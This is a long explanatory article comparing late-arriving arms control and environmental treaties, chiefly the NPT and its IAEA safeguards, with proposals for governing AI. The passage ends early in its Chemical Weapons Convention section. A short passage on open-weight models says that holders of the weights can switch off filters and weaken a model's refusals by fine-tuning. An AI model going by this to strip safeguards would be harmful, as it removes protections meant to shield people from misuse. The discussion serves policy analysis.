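# Arms control and environmental agreements reached after a technology had already spread

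## What it means for an agreement to come late

Arms control and environmental treaties limit what states, and the firms and people under their laws, may make, hold, trade or use. Some came early, such as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which barred nuclear weapons from orbit before any country had stationed one there. A late agreement is a treaty that states conclude when many states or firms already have, make or use the technology. Four large examples are the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), on nuclear weapons; the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993; the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines; and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

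People now cite these treaties in arguments about artificial intelligence, often as reassurance. The argument is that governments were late to limit nuclear weapons and nerve gas, yet the treaties worked well enough, so an agreement on AI can wait until the dangers are clearer or a disaster creates the will to act. In a short forum post, *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, Mcmurchie (2026) reports often hearing a version of this: "we had nukes and we learned to control our better nature". Mcmurchie finds that fair for nation states but doubts that it applies to AI, because future safety improvements may not undo the spread of capabilities that developers have already released.

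In another version, a disaster prompts the agreement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told an Indian broadcaster, in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, that the head of one AI company saw a Chernobyl-scale accident as the best case, "Because that would get governments to regulate". Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* adds that the executive expected governments to stay out otherwise, and a larger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe to follow. The executive was making a gloomy forecast about governments, not advising them to wait. Chernobyl is a mixed precedent. Within five months of the accident in April 1986, states working through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had agreed two conventions, one on warning neighbours of a nuclear accident and one on helping afterwards. Neither limited the building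 of reactors. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania seven years earlier had led to no treaty.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an essay published online in August 2025 to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against counting on a disaster to prompt action, mainly because people would draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies might respond that they must hurry to build a better AI for defence. The essay cites COVID-19, after which governments did not jointly restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though experts had not ruled out a laboratory leak. Published AI models raise a separate objection. Once the files are on the internet, nobody can collect every copy, so a treaty reached afterwards may be unable to control them.

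There are reasons not to regulate a technology too early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may be useless or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves societies exposed. Some treaties may also have been impossible any earlier. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports one scholar's view that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping further spread. A 1946 American plan for international control of nuclear materials had failed. If that view is right, agreement had to wait for those conditions, but the wait was not necessarily safe. Al-Sibai, in *Former Google CEO Warns AI Could Endanger Humanity Within Five Years*, quotes Eric Schmidt as saying that 18 years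 passed between the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and a treaty on nuclear tests.

Those who want an AI agreement soon also cite the old treaties, but for a narrower purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, takes them as proof that similar mechanisms are politically and practically feasible, but adds that this does not guarantee the same result for AI. Aaron Scher likewise says in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that nobody should expect it to be easy, but that states have done things like it before. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* partly disputes this, finding no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

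### Four things that can spread

"The technology had already spread" can mean several things. Knowledge spreads when enough people understand how to make something. The capacity to produce it spreads when many states or firms have the plant, materials and trained staff. Stockpiles spread when many states or firms hold finished weapons or materials, which inspectors can count and owners can destroy. Everyday use spreads when armies, businesses or households come to rely on the technology. The table shows roughly how far each of these had spread in the year each treaty opened for signature.

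| Treaty | Knowledge | Capacity to produce | Finished stocks | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Physics widely published, weapon designs secret | Five states had tested weapons; more had reactors | Nearly all American or Soviet | No use in war since 1945; civil reactors spreading |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Widespread | Within reach of most states with a chemical industry | Few states, chiefly Russia and the United States | Occasional use in war; many ingredients common in industry |
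| Ottawa Convention, 1997 | Widespread | Dozens of states | More than 100 states | Mines in the ground in dozens of countries |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Widespread | A limited number of chemical firms | Mostly inside equipment and foams already in use | Worldwide, in refrigerators, aerosols and foams |

Only the landmine ban came late by every measure. The NPT came after the physics had spread but before the weapon had, since most of the states that could have built one had not done so. Its negotiators were mainly trying to keep the number of nuclear-armed states from rising above five. A great many countries could make chemical weapons, but a few held nearly all the finished ones, which were stored in depots. The chemicals restricted by the Montreal Protocol were already in kitchen products all over the world, but relatively few firms made them. Specialists call the chemicals already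 in equipment and foams a bank, and they leak out over years whatever happens to production.

A treaty can come late in the spread of a technology but early in the harm it causes, a distinction that tends to get lost in the argument about disasters. Armies had used poison gas on a large scale in 1915, 78 years before the Chemical Weapons Convention, and landmines had been maiming civilians for decades before the 1997 treaty banning them. The Montreal Protocol also came after half a century of commercial production of ozone-depleting chemicals, but its purpose was to prevent damage that lay mostly in the future. Waiting for a disaster would mean being late in both senses, and the Montreal Protocol is poor support for doing that.

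### What an agreement can limit

A treaty can restrict four kinds of act: making a thing (which includes developing it), holding it, transferring it to others and using it. Treaties often restrict only some of these. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war but let states go on making and storing them, and several did so on a vast scale. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 closed this gap by forbidding members to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons and requiring them to destroy any they have (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The Ottawa Convention is nearly as broad.

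The NPT and the Montreal Protocol are narrower. The NPT bars states without nuclear weapons from making or acquiring them and bars the five recognised nuclear powers from handing them over, but it lets those five keep their own. The Montreal Protocol cuts production and trade but lets people keep running old refrigerators. Use that continues after a treaty may therefore be a breach, the act of a state that never joined, or something the treaty never covered. "Residual use" usually means use or production of a banned thing that continues after the ban, whether by parties, non-parties or armed groups, so it excludes running an old refrigerator, which the Protocol does not ban.

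The act an agreement restricts also affects verification, which is how parties check that others comply. Production may require a large plant or a rare material, and a stockpile needs storage space. A single transfer can be much harder to detect, and use may be discovered only when people fall ill or instruments pick up a gas in the air.

Many proposals for AI focus on the making of new models. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, for instance, Finke (2026) assumes a ceiling on the computing power a developer may use to train one model. Such a ceiling would restrict new models above the limit, but would not by itself affect models that people already have.

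### How a treaty binds

For most large treaties, a state's signature signals that it intends to join. General treaty law then bars the state from defeating the treaty's purpose, but the detailed duties do not yet apply. They apply only once the state has ratified the treaty, which means formally consenting to be bound, usually after its parliament has approved, and the treaty has entered into force. Entry into force depends on a condition in the treaty's own text, commonly a minimum number of ratifications. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications and took just over four years to enter into force, from January 1993 to April 1997. The other three took between one and two years. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has many more than 65 ratifications but is not in force, because its text lists 44 states that must all ratify and some never have.

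A treaty binds only the states that join it, called its parties, and does not normally bind companies directly. A government that has promised to end production must pass and enforce a law against it, so an agreement about a commercial product depends on how each party regulates its own firms.

States can also leave a treaty. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules, lets a state withdraw from a treaty on the terms that treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If a treaty has no exit clause, a state may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state may also withdraw because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the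 obligations they still have to perform.

Most arms treaties avoid that argument by including an exit clause with a notice period. The NPT also requires the departing state to explain which extraordinary events led it to leave. Finke notes that even with such clauses, parties may disagree about whether a withdrawal is valid, as they have over North Korea's departure from the NPT. For an AI agreement, Finke recommends four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. This is meant to give the parties time to respond before a rival outside the agreement can build enough to catch up. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements, 28 per cent of which had notice periods of four months or less.

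### Weights, closed models and open-weight models

A current AI model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, which is a number called a weight. During training, software runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The trained weights contain what the model has learned, and they are stored as an ordinary file. Twenty billion weights at two bytes each take up 40 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

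The file for a leading AI model costs almost nothing to copy but is expensive to produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and describes initial training runs that use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers that it controls or authorises, and customers use the model over the internet. The developer can watch for abuse, close an account or fix a fault for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, anyone may download the weights, run them on their own machine and modify them. "Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open-source", since a developer may publish the weights but keep the training data and code private. Closed models also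 vary in how closed they are, as some companies let customers adjust a model without giving them the weights.

The difference between open and closed models matters most for safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can switch off an outside filter, and can weaken the refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model further at a small fraction of the original cost. The same freedom makes open weights useful. A hospital can run a model without sending patients' records to another company, and researchers with little money can study a system they could never have built. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes tiers of release, chosen for each model according to its demonstrated safety and the risks of its setting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts advanced open-weight models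 only several months behind the best closed ones.

AI is hard to place in the table above. Much of the knowledge is public, and everyday use is common. Capacity to produce is harder to judge, because few organisations can afford to train a leading model from scratch, but many can adapt an existing one. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lowers the cost further, and some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples. A downloaded model counts as a finished stock, but its holder can make any number of copies.

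### Why germs and encryption come in

Each additional warhead, gas shell, landmine or tonne of refrigerant must be manufactured, whereas model weights can easily be copied. The four late agreements, taken alone, therefore cannot show how well controls work on a technology that is easy to copy. Two other cases help fill that gap.

A small sample of bacteria can be grown into a large quantity, so destroying a stockpile of biological weapons achieves less if a vial survives. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned these weapons but included no formal process for inspections. The Soviet Union ran a secret programme, which defectors exposed, according to Wasil and colleagues. It is hard to know how much of that failure was due to how easily bacteria can be regrown and how much to the lack of inspections. Even with a sample, a would-be attacker still faces the physical difficulty of growing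 the organism, keeping it alive and spreading it.

Encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can recover them, has almost none of those obstacles, because it is a file, like a set of weights. For much of the 1990s, the United States tried to restrict its export under the rules for munitions while copies circulated abroad. But only one country's export rules were involved, no treaty banned the software, and banks and ordinary internet users badly wanted it. The episode is therefore much weaker evidence about what states would do if they had all promised one another to stop than about whether a government can hold back a file that anyone can copy.

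## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the spread of nuclear technology

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which nobody can copy from a file or grow from a sample. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually to between 3 and 5 per cent for power reactors and to around 90 per cent for weapons. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the spent fuel. Both kinds of plant are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and harmful uses. The two materials are also a bottleneck for building weapons, because they are scarce and outsiders can monitor or withhold them.

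### What had spread by 1968

By 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested nuclear weapons. Israel had secretly built one in 1967, according to Carl Robichaud, a nuclear security grantmaker who reviewed the history in the magazine Asterisk.

Much of the science was already in print. The American government published an official account of its wartime bomb project within days of the attack on Nagasaki, and in 1955 governments released papers on reactors and plutonium separation at a UN conference in Geneva. Weapon designs remained secret, but the secrecy offered limited protection. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked three physicists with recent doctorates and no access to secret designs to design a bomb from public sources. The laboratory judged their design credible.

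Under the Atoms for Peace programme, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953, the United States supplied friendly countries with civilian nuclear technology, including research reactors and their fuel. Many governments were planning or building their own enrichment or reprocessing plants. From the 1950s, a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons. Sweden, Canada and Australia were among the first.

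In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. His warning drew on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight states that might acquire weapons by 1973 (China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel). McNamara thought many more could follow, because the cost might fall by a factor of two to five. Most forecasters then agreed that further spread was inevitable. The list was fairly accurate, since China, Israel, India and South Africa all went on to build nuclear explosives, though not all by 1973. The much wider spread that McNamara expected after them did not happen.

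The NPT came before the bomb itself had spread, so the states that joined in its first years as non-nuclear parties had no weapons to give up. Their joining is therefore poor evidence about whether states will give up something they already have. South Africa and three former Soviet republics are better evidence because they did give up weapons.

### What the parties promised

Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. Most of the bargain is in six of the eleven articles of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

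- Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or to help a state without them to make or acquire them. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.
- Article II commits every other party not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, and not to seek help in making them. The words about other devices matter because some governments then hoped to dig canals and mines with nuclear explosions, and a device for that purpose is hard to tell from a bomb.
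- Article III requires the non-nuclear parties to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. It also bars every party from exporting nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state unless IAEA safeguards will apply.
- Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to exchange equipment, materials and information for it.
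- Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. It sets no deadline.
- Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The same article gave the treaty an initial life of 25 years, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

Many of the states without weapons thought this unfair. Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*, and did not join until 1995. Article IV also leaves a gap. The treaty does not ban enrichment or reprocessing, so a government can lawfully build most of what it would need for a bomb. It could then withdraw under Article X and finish the bomb fairly quickly.

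### How IAEA safeguards work

Nothing in Article III restricts what a physicist may know. IAEA safeguards apply to the material, starting with a declaration in which the state lists its nuclear material and describes the plants that hold it. Each plant's operator keeps accounts, and inspectors compare these with what they find. At most reactors this is largely a matter of counting, because the fuel comes in large numbered assemblies that inspectors can seal or watch with cameras. At an enrichment or reprocessing plant the material is gas, liquid or powder, so inspectors have to weigh it, take samples and measure its radiation. They then work out a balance for the period:

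material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurement and no losses, the amount of nuclear material in a facility's records would match the amount measured. In practice there is always a gap, and inspectors have to judge whether it is an ordinary error or a theft.

Two targets guide that judgement. The first is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the IAEA figure allows for losses in manufacture. Some critics consider it too high, since a skilled designer could make a bomb with less.

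The second target is timeliness, meaning that inspectors should detect a diversion before the state can turn the material into weapon parts. In guidance quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA pessimistically assumes that the state already has the plants to process the material, has practised on substitutes, and has assembled and tested the rest of the device. On those assumptions, the state could turn separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium into weapon parts within days or weeks, so the IAEA aims to detect a loss of either within about a month. The goal is about three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

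### A reprocessing plant in numbers

A large reprocessing plant shows the limits of this accounting. Japan's plant at Rokkasho is designed to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Spent fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium, so at that capacity the plant would separate some 8,000 kilograms a year. The IAEA expects a measurement error at such a plant of about 1 per cent of the material passing through, which would be 80 kilograms of plutonium a year, or ten significant quantities.

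That 80 kilograms is a standard deviation, the typical size of the gap in a year when nobody has taken anything. If inspectors want no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they can raise the alarm only when the gap exceeds about 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kilograms. If someone removes 8 kilograms over the year, enough for one bomb, the chance of an alarm rises from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. This method alone has a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft only if the missing amount is at least about 3.3 standard deviations, which is 264 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities.

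Balancing the material accounts every month makes a sudden theft easier to detect. About 667 kilograms pass through in a month, so the error shrinks to just under 7 kilograms, and inspectors would very probably notice a loss of 22 kilograms. They would still miss someone taking less than a kilogram a month. Random errors partly cancel over a year and would leave an annual error of about 23 kilograms. But a miscalibrated instrument errs in the same direction every month, which brings the annual error back to 80 kilograms.

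In 2003, officials reported that Japan's smaller plant at Tokai had accumulated a plutonium shortfall of 206 kilograms over 25 years of operation. They later cut the figure to 59 kilograms after recalculating how much had decayed or gone into waste. Nobody found evidence that plutonium had been diverted.

At reprocessing plants, the IAEA supplements its accounting of nuclear material with cameras, seals, radiation detectors and on-site inspectors to detect material leaving by an unauthorized route. This is expensive, but very few non-nuclear-weapon states have reprocessing plants, so the IAEA can concentrate on them. Even perfect accounting covers only the plants that inspectors know about.

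### States that stayed outside and states that gave up weapons

The treaty was weak for several years. France and China joined only in 1992, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out while some of them worked on weapons. In 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The CIA then listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to follow.

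India's 1974 nuclear test led exporting countries to tighten their rules. That year they agreed on a "trigger list" of goods they should export only under IAEA safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also began meeting to set voluntary guidelines for sensitive sales. Membership of the NPT grew from 46 states to 91 by 1975, and is now 191, according to Asterisk. After 1974 only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998. Neither country has joined the treaty, nor has Israel.

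South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. It enriched its own uranium at a plant near Pretoria and completed six bombs of a simple design, in which a gun barrel fires one piece of uranium into another. The government feared Soviet-backed forces in the region and could not count on Western help, because apartheid had isolated it. By the end of the 1980s, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was winding down and the new president, F. W. de Klerk, wanted to end the country's isolation. He ordered the programme closed, and workers took the bombs apart. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and accepted IAEA safeguards on the uranium.

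In March 1993, de Klerk first told the public that the bombs had existed. By then IAEA inspectors were checking South Africa's declaration, which meant reconstructing how much weapons-grade uranium the plant had produced. They worked through years of daily operating records, at first found an apparent discrepancy, and eventually concluded that the declared amount was consistent with the records. South Africa's cooperation made this possible. The country had decided to disarm before it joined the NPT, so the treaty did not cause its disarmament, but membership gave it a way to prove what it had done.

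Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up nuclear weapons in the 1990s. These were Soviet warheads left on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up, and the three states traded them for economic and security assistance. Russia had promised to respect Ukraine's borders as part of the arrangement but invaded in 2014 and again in 2022, which may discourage other governments from making a similar trade.

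### Hidden programmes and North Korea's withdrawal

Iraq had been a party to the NPT since its early days, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, special UN inspection teams found a large secret nuclear weapons programme, part of it at the same research centre the IAEA had been visiting. The IAEA inspectors had checked what Iraq declared, as their mandate required, but had no routine right to look elsewhere.

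The largest changes to IAEA safeguards came after 1991 and altered the whole approach to verification (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024). The main legal change was the Additional Protocol of 1997. The protocol is voluntary, but a state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, relevant research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors may visit additional places at short notice, often 24 hours, and may wipe surfaces to check for traces of nuclear material. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements that year, and 137 of them also had the protocol in force. The IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use for 75 of the 137, but for 61 it could conclude this only about declared material.

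A private smuggling network exposed another weakness. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor to a European enrichment company, and took home designs for its centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium. Khan used the designs for Pakistan's own programme, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It also supplied Libya with drawings of a bomb. In 2003 the United States and its partners intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya, which then gave up its programme. Investigators also found digital weapon drawings on the computers of Swiss members of the network, and could not establish how many copies existed. But the drawings had not been enough for Libya to build a bomb, because it had not managed to enrich the uranium.

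North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. Their samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In March 1993 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty, then suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for eight years, then collapsed. In January 2003 North Korea again announced that it was leaving, and argued that only one day of the 1993 notice period remained. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

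*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that North Korea is the only state to have withdrawn from the treaty and that no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. That record is impressive, but North Korea separated its first plutonium while it was still a party. Inspectors detected the cheating, but nobody then managed to stop the programme.

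### Iran from 2002 to November 2026

Detection achieves little without a response. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* lists response, along with detection and timeliness, among the things a treaty's viability depends on. The IAEA cannot punish anyone. Its inspectors report to a 35-member Board of Governors. Thirteen members come from countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the wider membership elects the other 22. The Board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions, but any of the five recognised nuclear powers can veto them.

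Wasil and colleagues recount that an exiled opposition group, not the IAEA, revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. IAEA inspectors then confirmed violations, its Board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and several rounds of sanctions followed. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its programme and accept closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA reported that Iran was complying, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran then gradually abandoned the limits.

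On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day (Reuters, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026), and the United States joined in. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. That September the Security Council restored the UN sanctions it had suspended under the 2015 deal, and Iran said it would suspend cooperation with the IAEA (Davenport, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, 2025). Nuclear facilities came under attack again in a war that began on 28 February 2026 (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

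The main worry is uranium that Iran had already enriched. The news agency UNB gives the IAEA's figure as 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to ten bombs after further work. That amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven of what the IAEA calls "significant quantities". Iran has not said what became of the uranium. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) says that the only inspections the IAEA could report in November 2026 for the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. By then inspectors had lost track of the enriched uranium for 17 months, while the goal is to detect a loss of such material within about a month. They had also never visited an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the first attack. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds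 nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against and can veto any new sanctions, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action unlikely. Iran's ambassador said safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Western governments reply that, according to the IAEA's head, no technical obstacle remains. Iran's president offered to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

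Iran is still a party to the treaty. In early November it said it had not suspended its commitments, as Dominican Republic Post's *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026) reported. But members of parliament were debating withdrawal, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). By 23 November they had several withdrawal bills ready and were waiting for the leadership's decision, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

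### Warheads and the 2026 Review Conference

The states without nuclear weapons also have a grievance, about Article VI. The number of warheads in the world rose from nearly 40,000 in 1968 to a peak of about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. It has since fallen, mostly through agreements between Washington and Moscow and unilateral cuts. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated a total of 12,241 warheads in January 2025, of which about 9,600 were in military stockpiles and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

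| State | First test | Position under the NPT | Estimated warheads, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 (as the Soviet Union) | Nuclear-weapon state | 5,459 |
| United States | 1945 | Nuclear-weapon state | 5,177 |
| China | 1964 | Nuclear-weapon state, joined 1992 | 600 |
| France | 1960 | Nuclear-weapon state, joined 1992 | 290 |
| Britain | 1952 | Nuclear-weapon state | 225 |
| India | 1974 | Never joined | 180 |
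| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined | 170 |
| Israel | None acknowledged | Never joined | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | Announced withdrawal in 2003 | 50 |

The parties hold a review conference roughly every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. The eleventh, attended by 130 states, met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026 and failed to agree on one. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces much of the deadlock to one sentence in the draft, that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American delegates insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the drafters had removed a passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and never put the document forward.

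The 2026 NPT review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to wording about the Ukrainian nuclear power plant that it occupies. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these meetings should not focus on regional disputes, even if they cannot ignore them. Leaving Iran out of the text might have made agreement possible in 2026, but it would not have settled the underlying disputes. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The treaty remains in force, and a failed conference does not change anyone's legal duties.

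### Whether the treaty caused the restraint

Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared, but that alone does not show that the NPT limited their spread. Robichaud argues in Asterisk that most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages of a bomb and decided against it. Countries under American or Soviet protection had less need for their own weapons and risked losing that protection if they built them. Export controls, sanctions and the threat of attack made building a bomb harder or riskier. Robichaud thinks the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons, which the treaty helped establish, may matter more than any of these.

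Those who credit the treaty itself with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons argue that inspections give each state information about its neighbours, which makes cheating riskier and reduces the fear that others are secretly arming. They also argue that joining a treaty can strengthen domestic opponents of nuclear weapons.

Of 13 quantitative studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. The treaty's effect is hard to measure because states choose whether to join. Suppose that 90 of 100 states have no interest in a bomb and all of them join, along with five of the ten that do want one. Even if the treaty had no effect, 5 of the 95 members would pursue a weapon, compared with all 5 non-members, so a naive comparison would make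 the treaty look extremely effective.

In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, given its circumstances. They then matched country-years (one country in one year) that were similar on this and other measures but differed in whether the country had joined, and compared the two groups. The estimated chance that a state would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it, nearly a sixfold difference.

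Matching can correct only for what researchers can measure, and governments that want a bomb have good reason to hide that. The CSIS analysis describes three kinds of member that look the same in the data. Some states never wanted a weapon and lost nothing by joining. Others wanted one but joined under pressure, then found that inspections and the threat of sanctions hindered them. In a third group, one government joined and a later one regretted it, but saw that expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. The treaty restrained only the second and third kinds, and nobody can say with confidence how many there were. Secret programmes also rarely have a clear beginning or end, and with so few cases, a small change in how their dates are coded can alter a result. Fuhrmann and Lupu did find that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. Their study is therefore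 good evidence that the treaty restrained some states, though the sixfold figure is less certain than the direction of the effect.

The histories of individual countries suggest that the treaty and outside pressure often worked together. South Korea started a weapons programme in the early 1970s and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States, which kept troops in the country and guaranteed its defence, pressed it to stop. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and dropped the French purchase soon afterwards. American pressure was probably decisive, but ratification brought in inspectors who could check whether South Korea was keeping its word. They did not catch everything, and in 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had carried out small, undeclared experiments in enriching uranium and separating plutonium.

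## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the destruction of declared stockpiles

Chemical weapons are made from ordinary industrial chemicals, none of them as scarce as enriched uranium. The Chemical Weapons Convention also imposes heavier duties than the NPT, because no party may keep its weapons. Even the United States and Russia promised to destroy theirs under inspection.

### From Ypres to the Iran–Iraq war

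On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened cylinders holding more than 150 tonnes of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. Germany had plenty of chlorine because its dye industry made it in bulk. Both sides used gas for the rest of the war, killing about 90,000 people and injuring roughly a million.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of chemical weapons, and many governments joined on the condition that they could retaliate in kind. Italy, a party to the protocol, used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935. In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a German chemist looking for insecticides, found the first nerve agent, tabun. Nerve agents paralyse the muscles that control breathing and are far deadlier than chlorine. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each stockpiled tens of thousands of tonnes of nerve agents and mustard gas.

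Iraq used both against Iran in the 1980s, and in March 1988 killed several thousand people in its own Kurdish town of Halabja. It had bought many of its precursors, the ingredients that react to form a poison, from Western companies. In 1985 several exporting countries formed the Australia Group to coordinate their controls. According to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*, members were expected to refuse an export licence for listed goods if they suspected the buyer wanted them for weapons. By 1989 American intelligence officials thought as many as 20 countries might be developing chemical weapons. Only eight countries ever declared a stockpile under the Convention. Other suspects may never have had one, or may have destroyed or hidden theirs.

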